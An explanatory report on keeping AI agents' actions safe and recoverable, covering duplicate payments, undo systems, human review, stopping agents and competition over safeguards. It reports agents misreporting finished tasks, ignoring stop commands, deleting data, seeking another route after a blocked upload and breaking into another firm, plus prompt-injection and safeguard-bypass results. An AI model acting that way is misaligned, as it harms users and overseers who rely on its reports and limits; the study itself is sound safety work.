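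Zheng and colleagues used a simulated bank to test whether restoring an agent makes it repeat a payment. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They present the problem as an attack in which someone crashes the agent on purpose, but an accidental crash would have the same effect. They also found reports of problems with outside actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Many involved repeated actions, such as duplicate emails or charges, and none of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen only once. A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used, so the service that accepts approvals needs its own list of used ones.

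One remedy is for ordinary software to create the key. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the software calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the details of the request and the current time interval. If the restored agent writes the same request in the same interval, it gets the same key. But with ten-minute intervals, a retry 30 seconds later has a 5% chance of falling into the next interval and getting a new key. Changing "Invoice 17" to "invoice no. 17" would also produce a new key if the payment note is used to calculate it.

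*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) calculates the key from selected fields only and treats a repeat within 24 hours as a duplicate, so it can catch repeats even when the wording changes. However, if the fields are just the recipient and the amount, the software would also block a second $500 payment that the company owes Bob that day.

A better key identifies the debt. The shop could give its agent a payment tool that accepts only an invoice number. Ordinary software would look up the recipient and amount and always send the same key for that invoice. The restored agent could word its request differently without causing a second payment, and it couldn't split the payment in two. This only works for payments that have an invoice or similar record, and the bank must store the key long enough to recognize a repeated request.

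Zheng and colleagues propose the more general solution of recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. The software would return the earlier result if the request was for the same payment, and block a request for a different one until someone confirmed the change. They haven't tested this, and the second model could misjudge whether two requests are the same.

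### Can the agent check before it pays again?

The same problem can arise without a crash when a payment request times out. The agent doesn't know whether the bank received the request, so it might check the account before trying again. In Li's tests, this worked well when the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, with the six strongest models duplicating the action in 0.5% of runs. But when the original request was still on its way, they often checked, found nothing and sent another.

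Li proves that an agent that retries lost payments can't avoid every duplicate just by checking whether the first payment arrived. Until a delayed payment arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. If it would eventually pay again after a lost request, it will also pay again after a long enough delay.

Waiting longer before checking helps if the maximum delay is known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, the action happened exactly once in 43% of runs with a 60-second wait and in 99% with a 120-second wait. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait led to exactly one action in 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. With keys available for every request and software to attach them, 94% of runs had exactly one action, and the average run took a minute and a half. None of the 432 retries that reused the original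 key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from retries where the first request had no key or the agent had changed the key.

When strong models had no way to check, they duplicated actions in 13% of runs with a relevant fault, compared with about 30% when they could check. They usually asked a simulated operator instead, who knew the answer. One safety layer made a model less careful by announcing that it would verify actions before any retry. The model asked for help less often, and its duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. A company also can't rely on the agent to report the problem, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

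Weaker models struggle even when only the reply is lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, which succeeded in 84% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a reply was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the runs they would otherwise have completed. Keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% for a subscription payment and from 65% to 100% for a bank transfer.

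Across all 12 tasks, however, keys raised recovery only from 43% to 53%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only three tasks used a service that recognised keys. A private log on the agent's side barely helped, because it recorded that a request had gone out but not whether the service had acted on it. Recovery therefore depends partly on the company that runs the service.

### Systems that hold actions back

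Some research systems try to make a whole task reversible. *POLAR* (2026) describes two that rely on undoing actions, SagaLLM (2025) and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent with a list of the actions taken. Cordon and Atomix also hold some actions back, so that there is less to undo.

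Cordon makes file changes in a staged copy, queues messages and other outside actions, and checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. These results probably make Cordon look better than it is, because its developers built the workflows around harms that are hard to recognise from a single step. Two of the five kinds of harm were also leaks of secrets rather than damage to data.

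Cordon made little difference to the success rate on two sets of ordinary tasks. In the risky workflows, adding approvals raised the average time from 26 to 31 seconds, although a real reviewer would usually take longer than that to read a request.

Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but it holds irreversible ones, such as emails and bank transfers, until the rest of the transaction is ready. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 30 simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 tasks without leaving errors behind, a method based on checkpoints completed 16, and six other methods completed at most two. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoints.

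Atomix's strongest result is for emails, where it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. With 500 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The result also depends on the developer labelling the email tool as irreversible. If the tool were mislabelled, emails would go out immediately.

Holding an action back means the agent has to continue without its result. That is usually fine for an email, but a task that needs the confirmation number from a bank transfer can't continue. If Atomix releases two irreversible actions and the second fails, it can't take back the first.

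Both systems control only the actions that pass through them, so an agent with a token and an open network connection could bypass them. Cordon reduces this risk by blocking network access for commands unless the tool needs it, and even then it allows only listed sites. These limits would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, unless Railway had been on the list.

### Protecting a database that an agent manages

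Suppose the online shop lets an agent manage its order database by speeding up slow queries, changing table structures and removing old records. For each task, the shop gives the agent a new credential that can read the live database but write only to a test copy. Ordinary software then runs the finished change on another copy, shows the difference and applies the change to the live database if it stays within the limits. A circuit breaker halts the work after repeated time-outs or any attempt to exceed a limit.

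| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Most important protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reading customer records | Nothing to undo, unless the data leave the shop | Read-only access and a list of permitted destinations |
| Adding a column to a table | Usually | A trial on a copy and a tested way to reverse the change |
| Deleting old orders | Yes, while a copy remains | A limit on the number of records, soft deletion and a separate backup |
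| Permanently erasing soft-deleted orders | No, once the backups expire | No permission for the agent; a separate program does it after the waiting period |
| Emailing customers | No | A queue that holds the emails until the rest of the task succeeds, and a limit on the number |
| Issuing refunds | Only if the customer returns the money | A limit on the total, and a key that ordinary software fixes for each refund |

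The shop also has to consider what a database change triggers. Marking an order as shipped might automatically email the customer and charge their card. Restoring the database would change the order back but wouldn't recall the email or return the money, so the shop should treat this edit as irreversible.

For changes that the shop can undo, soft deletion and a separate backup are the most valuable protections, because they work whatever caused the mistake. They don't help with an action that can't be undone, so the safest choice there is a credential that doesn't permit it. If the agent's job requires the action, the shop needs a queue that holds it until the other steps have succeeded, an enforced limit on the total, and, for anything it might send twice, a key that stays the same on every attempt. The shop may also want a person to approve each release. A circuit breaker can still stop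 a series of wrong actions, but it can't reverse those already taken.

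## Can people catch the error, stop the agent and take over?

The online shop might want a person to approve its agent's irreversible actions, such as emailing every customer. An engineer would describe that person like any other component, by how often they miss an error, how long they take to respond and how much work they can handle.

### How often does a reviewer catch a dangerous command?

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%, also from Anthropic.

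A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 300 commands, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none. To find out, somebody has to plant dangerous commands and count how many the reviewer approves.

In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who click through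 quickly also see more prompts.

The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer looking after a live database. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It was replacing most prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks commands it classifies as destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands it would have blocked in this experiment. Even so, a reviewer who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still miss most of them.

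Based on the published counts, adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, so the harder commands seem to have been harder for both. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern for separately written programs.

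Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Would better prompts, or fewer of them, help?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. A developer who no longer writes commands gets less practice at recognising a bad one.

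People also tend to rely too much on automated systems, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which users act on the system's wrong advice or overlook problems it fails to flag. Researchers have found evidence of the bias in aviation and medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is, so better design could plausibly reduce it.

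Approval prompts could be better designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

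The study of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. But better displays may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

Agents could also ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth is likely to approve a dangerous action along with the routine ones. This argument is based on a model, not a study of people, and an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives some reason to doubt it.

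Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had requested.

| Who decided | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10 | 46% |
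| Rules that the participant had set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

So fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. Participants could have used the rules to block whole kinds of action, such as deletion, but they chose "ask me" for 81% of them and then usually said yes. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, and some participants may have liked the extra help, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. The last row leaves out actions that the participants' own rules had blocked or allowed.

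Many experienced users stop reviewing each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. The new strategy works only if the user is watching and the damage happens slowly enough for them to intervene.

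Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, though many of those rejections are probably about poor design rather than danger. A plan also can't cover a step the agent thinks of later. The PocketOS deletion was a response to an unexpected credential error, so a plan for the original job might not have included the deletion.

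OpenAI has also moved away from constant prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox, the isolated area where it can work freely. Anthropic still recommends that users review an agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### What happens to review when output doubles?

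If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to read each one, the person can check only three a minute. After an hour, 1,620 actions are waiting for review. The reviewer can hold up the work, skim the actions or let some through unread.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. By the end of the study, each active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice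 as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If these percentages apply to the same months as the totals, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review, although the number with a written comment also rose by about two-thirds.

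The obvious signs of trouble didn't appear. The share of pull requests the company merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

But neither measure shows that review was as good as before. Reviewers who approve more readily will keep the merge rate high even if the code is worse. Reversals are better evidence, but somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it, and a fault like Microsoft's July defect can stay hidden for months. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that harm could still appear more slowly. The automated reviewers may have replaced the useful part of human review, or the people who approved silently may never have caught many faults. The company could test this by planting faults, as Anthropic did with commands.

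Human review is also limited in some public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. Agents don't explain all of this gap, because people reviewed the same developers' work only about half the time in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

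### How many actions happen before a stop?

If somebody does notice a problem, the number of actions that get through is

action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the shop's agent is setting 30 wrong prices a minute. An employee notices odd prices after ten minutes, spends five minutes checking that nobody intended them, and takes one minute to shut the agent down. In those 16 minutes, the agent sets 480 wrong prices.

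| Change to the example | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| The employee may stop the agent first and check afterwards | 330 |
| A monitor raises the alarm after one minute | 210 |
| A limit allows only three changes a minute | 48 |
| Ten agents make the same mistake at once | 4,800 |

Detection is usually the longest part of the response, and at the AI companies it took days or weeks. The number of actions an agent takes before someone stops it is a good guide to the damage only when each action does a similar amount of harm. The deletion at PocketOS took one request and nine seconds, so no reviewer could have noticed, decided and intervened in time, and only a safeguard already in place could have prevented the loss.

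Stopping an agent can also take longer than people expect. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she had shut down every process on the machine.

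After seeing the deletions, Yue needed only about a minute to decide what to do, but she had no working way to stop them remotely. Her messages were more text for the model to read, no more binding than the instruction it had lost. A proper stop control works from anywhere and ends the program or revokes its credential without involving the model. Neither method can recall a request that an outside service has already accepted. The agent had worked well on Yue's small test inbox, so a company should test its stop control during a full-sized task.

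Refusing one command does not necessarily stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, and that route may be worse. Anthropic describes an internal case where an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The classifier blocked this. Claude Code now returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

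### Where can the work safely stop?

Stopping an agent immediately can leave its work half done. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 orders to a new table by copying each one and then deleting the original. If it halts after 4,000, the website may read from one table and the warehouse from the other, and each will find only some of the orders. If the agent halts between copying an order and deleting the original, that order will be in both tables, and the warehouse may ship it twice.

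A safe stopping point is a moment when all finished work is consistent, no request is waiting for an answer, and a record shows where to resume. The shop could create such points by moving the orders in batches of 500 and having its software read from both tables until the move is complete. It could make each batch a database transaction, which applies either all of its changes or none. If the database moves ten orders a second, a stop request would wait at most 50 seconds for the batch to end. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but add some overhead.

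Waiting is the wrong choice if the batch is doing the damage. An agent that is deleting the wrong orders could delete up to 500 more before it stopped. The shop therefore also needs an emergency stop, which cuts the agent off at once and cancels the unfinished transaction. An emergency stop can't recall emails already sent, so somebody would have to check the logs to find out which customers received one. The shop should decide in advance which stop suits each task, because whoever receives the alarm may have only seconds to choose.

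### Taking over by hand

After the agent stops, somebody still has to do its work, and they need information that survives outside the agent's systems. PocketOS needed such information when it rebuilt bookings by hand.

People usually can't match the agent's pace. Suppose the shop's agent answers 600 customer requests a day, and two employees can each handle 12 an hour. In an eight-hour day they would get through 192, so the backlog would grow by 408 a day. A manual procedure therefore has to set priorities, such as dealing with failed payments before questions about sizes.

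Employees may also have forgotten how to do the work. Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee fast automated systems may gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need, and that this can start long before anything visibly fails. Practical obstacles may also stop employees from taking over, such as a refund system that only the agent's account can open.

The shop could find these problems by switching the agent off for an afternoon every few months and having employees do its work from written instructions, using their own accounts. Like Grigorev's nightly test of his restored backup, this would test the fallback before anyone needed it. Work would be slower that afternoon. How often to practise is mostly guesswork, since there is little direct evidence from businesses that use agents.

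### Can a second model take over?

A company can lose access to its AI model without warning, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. The order immediately barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms.

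The disruption was probably milder than it sounds, because customers had only three days to start relying on Fable 5 and could return to an older model, as Anthropic had suspended only its two newest. Losing a model that a business had relied on for a year would be harder, and customers would need a second provider if an order or outage affected all of a developer's models. Buying the same model through another company's cloud wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had to restore access there too.

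Two providers can still fail for the same reason. During Microsoft's November outage, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's connections to Microsoft 365 had trouble, so switching models would have done little to help an agent that needed to read company email.

A substitute model may also behave differently under the same prompts and permissions, because the model determines which of the permitted actions the agent takes. Suppose the shop asks its agent to "clear out" old orders. The usual model has always moved them to an archive, so nobody has noticed that the agent's credential also permits permanent deletion. A substitute might interpret the same request as an instruction to delete them.

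A substitute with a similar average record can still be much worse at a particular task. In the Texas A&M tests, models that differed little overall behaved very differently in the Replit case.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of deliberate attacks, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. The two developers' models ran in different harnesses, so the models may not account for the whole gap. But a company that switches providers often switches harnesses too, so it would experience the combined effect.

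The shop should therefore test the substitute model on copies of its own tasks before an emergency. It could also give the substitute a small share of the real work all year, so that employees learn how it usually behaves. In an emergency, switching is safest at a clean stopping point, because the substitute would otherwise take over unfinished actions and another model's notes. The substitute could start with permission only to read and propose changes, and get wider access once employees have watched it work.

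Even the original model may return changed. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, handles the blocked requests. A company that went back to Fable 5 in July could therefore have had two models working on one task, and would have needed to repeat its tests.

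## Does competition lead firms to spend too little on safeguards?

A company that practises working without its agent loses an afternoon each time, and a backup in a separate account costs money every month. Whether a company takes these precautions depends on how much of the loss from a failure it would bear itself, and perhaps on what other companies do. Economists have modelled both factors, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

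### Losses that fall on somebody else

Suppose a hosting company could spend £3 million on a safeguard that prevents £8 million of expected losses (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability). The total net gain to everyone would be £5 million. But if the company bears only 30% of the losses, the safeguard saves it £2.4 million, leaving it £600,000 worse off. It would buy the safeguard only if it bore more than 37.5% of the losses.

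The PocketOS deletion spread losses this way. It caused a chaotic Saturday for car rental firms and the people collecting cars, none of whom had chosen the agent, the token or the hosting company.

This problem would arise even without competition, because a monopoly would make the same calculation. Competition could even help. If the hosting company's customers bear the other 70%, the safeguard is worth £5.6 million to them, so they would gain by paying an extra £600,000 for it, and a rival that offered it could win their business.

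Competition rewards safer companies only if customers can tell which ones are safer. Railway's customers could easily compare prices, but few would have checked whether deletions made through the API could be undone, like those made on the dashboard. When customers can't see a safeguard, the company that pays for it has higher costs but no more sales, and price competition makes the safeguard harder to afford.

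Some customers do pay for protection. Dataiku, Cyera and 1Password, whose research appeared earlier, all sell tools for managing AI or securing data. But customers mostly buy safeguards that protect themselves. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke in, so it had no ordinary way to pay for better isolation of those agents. The argument that firms will spend too little on safeguards is strongest when the victims are outsiders like Hugging Face.

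### When one firm's safety depends on another's

A firm may also have less reason to protect itself when other firms are careless. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, used the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline.

The same model can describe two firms whose agents exchange orders. Suppose a serious mistake costs a firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a mistake by its own agent. Protection costs 15 and removes that risk. If one firm is unprotected, there is also a 40% chance that a mistake there will spread to the other, whether or not the other is protected. As in the airline model, a second mistake adds nothing to a firm's loss.

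| Expected cost to this firm | The other firm protects | The other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 15 | 55 |
| This firm doesn't | 20 | 52 |

Protection costs each firm 15. It is worth 20 to a firm if the other firm also protects, but only 12 if the other doesn't, because some of the losses it prevents would then come from the other firm anyway. It is therefore stable for both firms to protect or for neither to, since neither would gain by changing alone. But each firm's expected cost is 15 if both protect and 52 if neither does.

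Here a believable promise from one firm would be enough to persuade the other. If protection cost 30, a promise wouldn't help. Each firm would prefer to go without protection whatever the other did, even though both would be better off paying 30 than facing an expected loss of 52. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms would need an enforceable agreement or outside pressure to escape it.

The number of firms matters too, and so does how far damage can travel. A bomb in a transferred bag can destroy only one aircraft, but a virus on one computer may reach every other computer on the network. Kunreuther and Heal give a formula for each case. With the numbers above, protection is worth the following to a firm when no other firm has it:

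| Unprotected other firms | Each can damage only one other firm | Each can damage every other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 13.3 | 0.2 |

A wrong order sent from one company's agent to another's is more like the bag. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published is more like the virus, since 15 systems ran it within about an hour. In the last row, a firm that protected itself would almost certainly suffer the loss anyway. Even if protection cost 10, the firm would protect itself only if at least eight of the other nine firms had done so.

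These results depend on the safeguard stopping only failures that start inside the firm that buys it. A separate backup, however, can restore data whatever destroyed them. If a backup removed the whole loss, it would be worth 20 when the other firm was protected and 52 when it wasn't, so a firm would have more reason to buy one when the other was unprotected. (Kunreuther and Heal find a similar reversal for vaccines, which people have more reason to get when others haven't.) Interdependence could therefore lead firms to spend too little on checking what their agents send out, but it shouldn't lead them to neglect backups.

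Competition probably has only a weak effect on safeguard spending at present. Few of the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 connected agents on purpose, and nobody seems to have measured how often one firm's agent causes a loss at another. If the chance of a mistake spreading were 5% instead of 40%, protection would be worth 19 when the other firm was unprotected and 20 when it was protected, so the other firm's choice would hardly change the value of protection.

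### When speed wins the prize

In the two models so far, firms don't compete for anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

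A team's "enmity" *e* measures how much it minds losing. Its payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if another team does. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and there are *n* teams. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

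*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1, this gives:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |

The race can become more dangerous when each team learns its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that finds it is weak knows that it can win only by taking risks. However, when teams know their own capability and capability matters much more than caution, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

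This model is much harsher than the market for AI agents because it assumes that one team takes the whole prize, safety always slows a team down, and the teams choose only once. Companies that sell coding agents share a market and deal with the same customers for years, so a careless company may lose business. The model is more useful for thinking about a race to a decisive breakthrough than about whether a hosting company will add an undo period.

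In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that making a system safer always makes it perform worse. In their model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and a number *θ* sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and a developer has a 10% risk of disaster. If the developer doubles the computing power for both, the risk rises when *θ* is above 1 (to about 11.7% at *θ* = 1.5) and falls when *θ* is below 1 (to about 8.5% at *θ* = 0.5).

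Jensen and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be small or absent when buyers reject unsafe products, as most people would reject an unsafe self-driving car. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix an agent that sometimes deletes databases, because that fault makes it a worse product. They have less commercial reason to fix a fault that harms only people other than their customers.

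### How the forces combine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which developers can also impose losses on others. Three developers each choose how much computing power to use to make their AI systems more capable. Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also increases the risk that somebody loses control of an AI, which would destroy all three businesses. In the main version of the model, each developer counts only a third of the extra risk it creates.

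| Version of the model | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full race | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule sets the pace for everyone | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 63 percentage points of the 69-point gap between the full race and the common rule. If each developer first counts all the risk it adds, that closes 42 points, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27. The contest and the uncounted risk multiply each other's effects, so there is no single answer to which one causes the danger.

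The table can't show how strong competition really is, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the contest's strength so that developers would spend 50% on capability. The model also fixes the share of computing power spent on safety at 5%, so it can explain how fast developers go but not how much they spend on safeguards.

When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% in one variation, the developers raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. This fits Sagan's warning that extra protection can encourage people to take more risks.

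### Do people in a race behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, with the risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

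People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent's unsafe choices. After adjusting for a player's first choice and position in the race, the player's odds of choosing unsafely were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

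The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safely, a player who was further ahead was less likely to take a risk, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The pattern weakened or reversed for players who had just made an unsafe choice. These findings also came from a search after the main predictions failed, so they need testing in a new experiment.

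Every pair in the experiment was competing, and no group developed the same technology alone, so the results can't show that competition made people less careful. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier mathematical model of such a race. The experiment therefore leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes the economic argument strongest.

### Drift without a decision

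In these models, somebody compares a safeguard's cost with its benefit and decides not to adopt it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought accidents often develop without any such decision. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

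Managers ask for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safe operation. People notice the cost and effort every day, but they may not know where the safety limit is until they cross it.

Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

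Backup protections can hide the drift. If a system has several defences, removing one has no immediate effect, so people may conclude they never needed it. Suppose an agent's check prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 2% chance of happening each month. A company that switches off the check has a 78% chance of getting through the next year without that accident. If it does, it will have saved time and money, and its records will make the decision look right.

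Agent users have made similar small decisions. Many experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each action, and Grigorev kept two websites' infrastructure together to save a few dollars a month.

Rasmussen's theory explains some failures better than a race does, but he relied largely on accident reports. Investigators who know the outcome can usually find steps that led to it, and they don't investigate companies that drifted and then corrected themselves. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the idea is consistent but not how often drift happens.

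Competition strengthens the pressure for efficiency, though a public agency with a tight budget could also drift toward unsafe operation. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only as long as managers kept pushing them. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe operation was and let them practise working near it. For an agent, that could mean displaying how many records its credential would let it delete.

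### Anthropic's changed pledge

The most direct evidence that competition affects a developer's safety commitments comes from Anthropic. In 2023 it published a policy for preventing catastrophes such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

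The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

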